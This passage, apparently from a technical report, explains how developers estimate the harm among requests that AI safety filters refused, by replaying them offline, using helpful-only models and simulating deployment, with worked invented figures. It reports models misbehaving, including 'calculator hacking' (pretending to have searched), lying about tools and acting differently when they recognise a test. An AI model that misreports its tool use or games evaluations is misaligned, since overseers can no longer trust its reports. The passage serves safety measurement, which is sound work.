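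When the range is too wide, breaking it down by band can show which information is worth collecting. The low, middle and high bands contribute 1.0, 2.0 and 1.8 points to the 4.8-point range, so an analyst who assumes nothing should investigate the middle band first. An analyst who assumes that refused requests are between one and five times as harmful as served ones would start with the high band, where the possible number of harmful responses ranges from 180 to 900, compared with 40 to 200 in the middle band.

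Suppose the operator obtains responses to 200 randomly chosen refused requests in each band, and graders find 0, 12 and 60 harmful ones in the low, middle and high bands. The approximate 95% intervals for the number of harmful responses among all refused requests in each band would then be 0 to 18, 63 to 205 and 430 to 660. Adding these to the 229 observed gives an overall rate of between 0.7% and 1.1%. Those 600 responses would therefore cut the range from 4.8 points to 0.4. The operator still could not tell whether the rate exceeds the 1% limit, but more than half of the remaining uncertainty would come from the high band, so the operator would know to sample there next.

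Wide bounds are harder to justify for an outside evaluator who cannot obtain any of the missing responses. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) observes that every method of filling in such outcomes depends on unverifiable assumptions, and an evaluator who needs a narrower range has to pick one of these methods. A break-even figure is probably the most useful thing for this evaluator to publish, because readers who know more about the filter can compare it with their own estimate of how harmful the refused requests were.

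## Generating the missing responses

A lender can only find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid by making the loan, and it loses money if the borrower defaults. A chatbot developer can run a blocked request through the model offline and have a grader read the response without showing it to any user. The developer then has real outcomes for some of the refused requests and does not have to infer those outcomes from served requests.

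### What each design measures

The right design depends on what refused the request, and each design answers a different counterfactual question.

| Design | What refused the request | What the graded response represents |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the withheld responses | Output filter | The response the user would have seen with the filter off |
| Run the blocked requests through the model | Input filter | A typical response to that request with the filter off |
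| Run the refused requests through the same model again | The model | Usually another refusal |
| Run them through a version trained without refusals | The model | The behaviour of a different model |

With an output filter, the withheld responses already exist, so the developer only has to save them. In the earlier example, the filter withheld 305 of 1,000 responses. If graders read a random 60 of the 305, they would find about 53 harmful ones, which implies about 270 among all 305. Adding the 30 harmful responses that users saw gives a rate of 30% of all 1,000 responses, plus or minus about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3% among the responses that users saw. Some filters stop a response partway through, and the developer then has to let the model finish it offline so that graders can judge the whole response.

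An input filter blocks a request before the model responds, so the developer has to generate the missing response by replaying the request. The replay should use the same model version, system instructions, earlier conversation and temperature as the live system. The new response will differ from the one the user would have received, but it comes from the same distribution, which is enough to estimate a rate. Replaying requires the full text of each blocked request, so a log that holds only category codes is not sufficient.

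Replay is less informative when the model itself refused. In Larsen's test of four open models, most harmful prompts got the same label on all 20 tries, so replaying a refused prompt will usually produce another refusal. If the question is what the system would do without its external filters, that refusal is a valid outcome and counts as harmless. But it doesn't show what the model would have written had it complied.

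Developers can study that question with a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to follow instructions without refusing. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign, the finished model kept refusing. A helpful-only version attempted the task and fell well below the level needed to run a campaign on its own. Without that version, the evaluators could not have told whether the finished model had a dangerous ability that it was refusing to use. Anthropic also used a helpful-only version in its influence-campaign test of Claude Mythos 5.1.

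A helpful-only version's harm rate does not estimate the released model's harm rate. Suppose the model itself refused 1,000 of the 1,800 refused high-band requests in the invented log, and a helpful-only version gave harmful responses to 900 of those 1,000. Adding those 900 to the total would count responses that the released model would rarely have written, even with every filter off.

### A random sample of refused requests

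Generating 4,800 responses is easy, but grading them by hand is slow, so a developer will usually grade a sample. Suppose an input filter made all the refusals in the invented log, and the operator replays 300 randomly chosen refused requests from each band. The results below are also invented, and are worse than those from the smaller hypothetical sample earlier.

| Risk band | Refused | Graded | Harmful | Harmful rate | Estimated harmful among all refused |
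|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 300 | 3 | 1% | 10 |
| Middle | 2,000 | 300 | 24 | 8% | 160 |
| High | 1,800 | 300 | 120 | 40% | 720 |
| All | 4,800 | 900 | 147 | 18.5% | 890 |

The 18.5% in the last row is 890 divided by 4,800. Dividing 147 by 900 would give 16.3%, which is too low because high-band requests make up a smaller share of the sample than of the refused requests.

Adding the 229 harmful responses among served requests gives a total of 1,119, or an overall rate of 1.12%, with a 95% interval of about 1.00% to 1.24%. Assuming ignorability gave 221 harmful responses among the refused requests and an overall rate of 0.45%, which in this example understates the harm from refused requests by a factor of four. Parceling with a multiplier of three gave 0.89%, also below the interval. No single multiplier would have been right for every band, because refused requests in the sample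 were ten times as harmful as served ones in the low band and four times as harmful in the other two.

The calculation is a form of reweighting. The operator drew 300 of the 1,800 refused requests in the high band, so each graded request represents six refused ones. The operator drew at random within each band, so ignorability and positivity hold by design among the refused requests. Choe and colleagues' proposal to guarantee a minimum chance of an answer has the same advantage, but offline replay does not require showing harmful responses to users.

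The operator could have divided the 900 gradings better among the bands. The high band accounts for about 72% of the variance, because it is large and its outcomes are the hardest to predict. Grading about 60 low-band, 320 middle-band and 520 high-band requests would have narrowed the margin of error from 0.12 to 0.10 percentage points. An operator does not know the rates in advance, but a pilot of 50 requests per band would give rough estimates.

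It is usually better to grade one response to each of many requests than several responses to each of a few. Suppose 40% of high-band requests always draw a harmful response and the rest never do. Grading one response to each of 300 requests gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. Grading ten responses to each of 30 requests takes the same work but gives a standard error of 8.9 points, because all ten responses to a request get the same verdict. Repeated responses are more useful for finding which requests are risky.

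### Prompts answered with the filter off

Hu and colleagues, at Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, ran their unfiltered test on two models. GPT-4 received 289 of the 1,250 hand-written prompts and GPT-5.1 received the other 961, without system instructions. The models could still refuse, so the test measures how they behave with the filter off. Hu and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5 on 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public collection of user messages, using a different filter and automatic graders instead of human ones.

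The published totals show how often the prompts or responses that each filter would have blocked were harmful.

| Prompts | Filter | Harmful responses among cases it would block | Harmful responses among the rest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Input | 30 of 622 (4.8%) | 16 of 628 (2.5%) | 1.9 |
| Hand-written | Output | 16 of 120 (13.3%) | 30 of 1,130 (2.7%) | 5 |
| ToxicChat | Input | 59 of 726 (8.1%) | 16 of 4,928 (0.3%) | 25 |
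| ToxicChat | Output | 40 of 230 (17.4%) | 35 of 5,424 (0.6%) | 27 |

Even the output filters, which read the response, would have blocked mostly harmless responses. Assuming that every blocked case would have caused harm would be wrong for at least 82% of them.

Ignoring the blocked cases would also be a serious mistake, at least on ToxicChat. There, 0.3% of the responses shown were harmful with the input filter on, compared with 1.3% with it off.

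The ratio for input filters is 1.9 on the hand-written prompts and 25 on ToxicChat, mainly because the prompts that the filter let through differ. Annotators wrote the first set about hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, so many of the prompts that passed the filter still touched on these subjects, whereas most ToxicChat prompts are innocuous. The ToxicChat ratio may also be too high because the filter's makers trained it on about half of those prompts. On the other half, 25 of the 340 blocked prompts drew harmful responses, compared with 12 of the 2,513 others, a ratio of about 15. A developer that borrowed any of these ratios as a parceling multiplier could be wrong by a factor of ten.

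The harmfulness of a prompt also does not determine the harmfulness of the response. In the hand-written set, 581 of the 618 prompts that people judged harmful got harmless responses, and 9 of the 632 harmless prompts got harmful responses. One of those nine prompts was a sentence describing the thumbscrew as an early modern torture instrument, and GPT-4 replied with a detailed account of how it crushes fingers.

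Hu and colleagues replayed 150,454 production inputs, which provides a little evidence from ordinary traffic. Adding an input filter to the output filter blocked about 52 more inputs. The published rates imply that two of those 52 (about 4%) would have drawn harmful responses, compared with 118 of the roughly 150,000 inputs that got past both filters (0.08%). Two cases are too few for a reliable rate, and an automatic grader supplied all the labels.

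### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Replay is useful only if the offline response resembles what the live system would have produced. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) reports a large test of this. To forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release, the researchers took conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next response. A grading model checked each response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hate, sexual content and false claims about tools. After the release, the researchers ran the same grading model on the new model's real traffic and compared the rates.

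The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the replay system after the model's release. The table shows some of the results as rates per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
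|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When the rate of a category of disallowed content changed by at least half between one model and the next, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's standard test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted it correctly in seven.

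A baseline that assumed no change from the previous model was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better where behaviour had changed most, and was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least half.

The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast rate.

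Williams and colleagues separated two possible causes of such errors. They measured the effect of the replay environment by running GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations and comparing the result with its real behaviour. They measured the effect of changed traffic by comparing that replay with one on GPT-5.2's conversations. The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main fault was a difference between the software that generated the replayed responses and the software that served users, and they have since fixed it.

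A developer that replays last month's blocked requests through the same model avoids errors from changes in traffic, but it can still make the kinds of error that were largest in OpenAI's study. It can check for them by also replaying some served requests. In the middle band of the invented log, 2% of served responses were harmful, so replaying those requests should also produce about 2% harmful responses. If it produced 0.5%, the developer would have reason to distrust the results for refused requests too.

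Models also behave differently when they recognise a test, but replayed conversations seem to avoid this problem. In a study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for six groups of conventional tests.

The study was not designed to measure refused requests. It covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out Temporary Chats, employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, outside developers' applications, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with a file attached. Williams and colleagues do not say how they handled messages that a filter had blocked. In a related post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) explain that they kept the full set of safety systems running, so their rates describe the deployed product. That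 is the right choice for forecasting what users will see, but to learn what a filter prevented, a developer would have to run the replay with that filter off.

### Replay with public conversations

Outside evaluators rarely have access to private logs, so the OpenAI researchers also tried replaying WildChat, the public collection that Kireyev used. They generated new responses to 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were correct about which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

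Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. That is precise enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to check a system against a 1% limit. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tool use, which few WildChat conversations involve.

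Public conversations give an outside evaluator realistic requests to send, but a commercial system with its filter on will probably refuse the dangerous ones, so their outcomes will still be missing. An evaluator can run an open model without external filters, as Cognetti and Krishnamachari did. For a closed model, only the developer can switch the filter off or let someone else do so.

### Requests that involve tools

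Many systems now edit files, send messages and run programs. A replay that did these things for real could cause the harm it was meant to measure. But if the replay has no tools, the model may behave quite differently from how it would in the live system.

Williams and colleagues tested a compromise in which a second model simulates the tools by generating plausible results. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex. They gave a third model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, it chose the simulation 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. This raised the error rate to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

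A simulation that looks real may still give the wrong rate of harm, so the researchers also compared rates of misbehaviour. When they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, the rates were similar to those in the real data.

Refused requests are harder to simulate than these sessions. The simulator succeeded partly because it had the original session, which showed what each tool had returned. When the system refuses a request, the log ends, so there are no later tool results to copy. A developer could still use the saved code and the database of past results, but OpenAI's figures do not measure how realistic a simulation of refused work would be.

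### One model with and without strong safeguards

In November 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The underlying model is the same, but the users may differ, so comparing the two sets of logs might not show what Fable's safeguards prevent.

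This comparison is unreliable because the two models have different users. Suppose Fable's safeguards block two kinds of cybersecurity request in equal numbers, and that with the safeguards off, 2% of responses to the first kind and 40% of responses to the second would be harmful. The harm rate for the blocked requests would then be 21%. If 90% of the cybersecurity requests from Mythos's approved users are of the first kind and the rest are of the second, the rate in the Mythos logs would be only 5.8%. These figures are invented, but approved security teams very probably send a different mix of requests than the public does.

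An analyst could reweight the Mythos logs to match the mix of requests that Fable blocks. Mythos answers kinds of request that Fable may never answer, so using its logs would repair a failure of positivity. But approved organisations may never send the most dangerous requests, and reweighting cannot add them. A grader might also judge the same exploit code harmless in a security firm's conversation and harmful in a stranger's.

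The Fable side of the comparison is harder to interpret because another model can answer flagged requests. When Anthropic launched the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, Fable's classifiers passed flagged requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos 5 scored far higher on tests such as exploit development. Grading the fallback answers could badly underestimate how harmful the responses of Fable's own model would have been.

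"Without safeguards" can also mean different things for different users. Anthropic gave its cybersecurity partners a version of Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and planned a biology programme that would lift the biology safeguards and keep the cybersecurity ones.

Sending the same tasks to both versions removes the difference in users. Anthropic did this with a set of cybersecurity tests, running Fable 5 in a mode that blocked requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and found that the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress. The tests show what the safeguards can stop, but they are not a sample of public requests. To directly estimate the harm rate with the filter off, Anthropic could take a random sample of the requests that Fable's classifiers flagged and run them through Mythos offline, with the same instructions.

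### Privacy and retention

Replay requires the developer to keep refused requests and have a person or an automatic grader read the results. Privacy rules can prevent either. Hu and colleagues could not let anyone read the production traffic they replayed, so they could not check the automatic grader's verdicts on it.

Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days. It uses the data only for safety-related purposes and logs each time a person views it. Measuring what the safeguards prevent seems to fit that purpose, but the sampling would have to happen within the 30 days. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI newsletter, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic plans to let business customers hold these records in their own cloud storage. Anthropic might then need a customer's cooperation to replay that customer's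 requests.

Gaps in the retained data bring back the original problem of selection bias. If people with dangerous requests prefer temporary chats, and the sample leaves those chats out, the estimate will be too low however carefully the developer samples the rest. Replay also creates a store of the text that the filters are meant to suppress, and the developer has to protect that store from theft.

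### What the user would have done next

A replay normally produces one response, but some harm builds up over a conversation. The developer cannot continue the replayed conversation with the user's next logged message, because the user wrote it in reaction to the refusal. A second model could play the user, but the result would depend on how persistent or skilful the developer made the simulated user.

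In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. Their method starts from real conversations that may already be many turns long, so it captures some of the build-up over earlier turns. Refused requests may be different, because the first substantive answer could open a line of conversation that the log does not contain.

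### Grader error and rare events

Hu and colleagues compared their automatic ToxicChat grader with human labels on prompts. It caught 88% of the toxic prompts, and 84% of the prompts it flagged were toxic. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 2.6% of the harmless prompts. The researchers did not compare the grader with human labels on responses, where its accuracy could differ.

A developer that trusted a grader with errors of that size would misjudge served requests the most, even though it already had every response to them. In the invented log, the grader would wrongly flag about 2,500 of the 94,971 harmless served responses, when only 229 served responses were harmful. Among the 4,800 refused requests, its errors would nearly cancel, because it would miss about 109 of the 890 harmful responses and wrongly flag about 102 harmless ones.

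People can correct an automatic grader's count by checking a random sample of its verdicts. Suppose the grader marks 1,000 of the 4,800 replayed responses as harmful. People then read a random tenth of the responses and find 11 fewer harmful ones than the grader did there. Multiplying by ten lowers the estimate by 110, to 890. This is the doubly robust formula with a known chance of selection, so the estimate is right on average even if the grader is poor, though a poor grader makes it less precise. In their ToxicChat test, Hu and colleagues counted responses that got no verdict as harmful, so that a grading failure could not make a system look safer.

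Even with perfect grading, a simulation can miss very rare harms. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest oversampling riskier conversations and then correcting for it. A filter's risk scores offer one way to choose these conversations, because they already rank the traffic by risk.

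Even so, replaying refused requests can miss rare, extremely dangerous responses. Suppose one in 1,000 refused high-band requests would draw such a response. A sample of 300 would have a 26% chance of including at least one, and replaying all 1,800 would have an 83% chance. If the sample of 300 contained none, the 95% upper limit on the rate would still be about 1%, or 18 such responses among the 1,800 requests.
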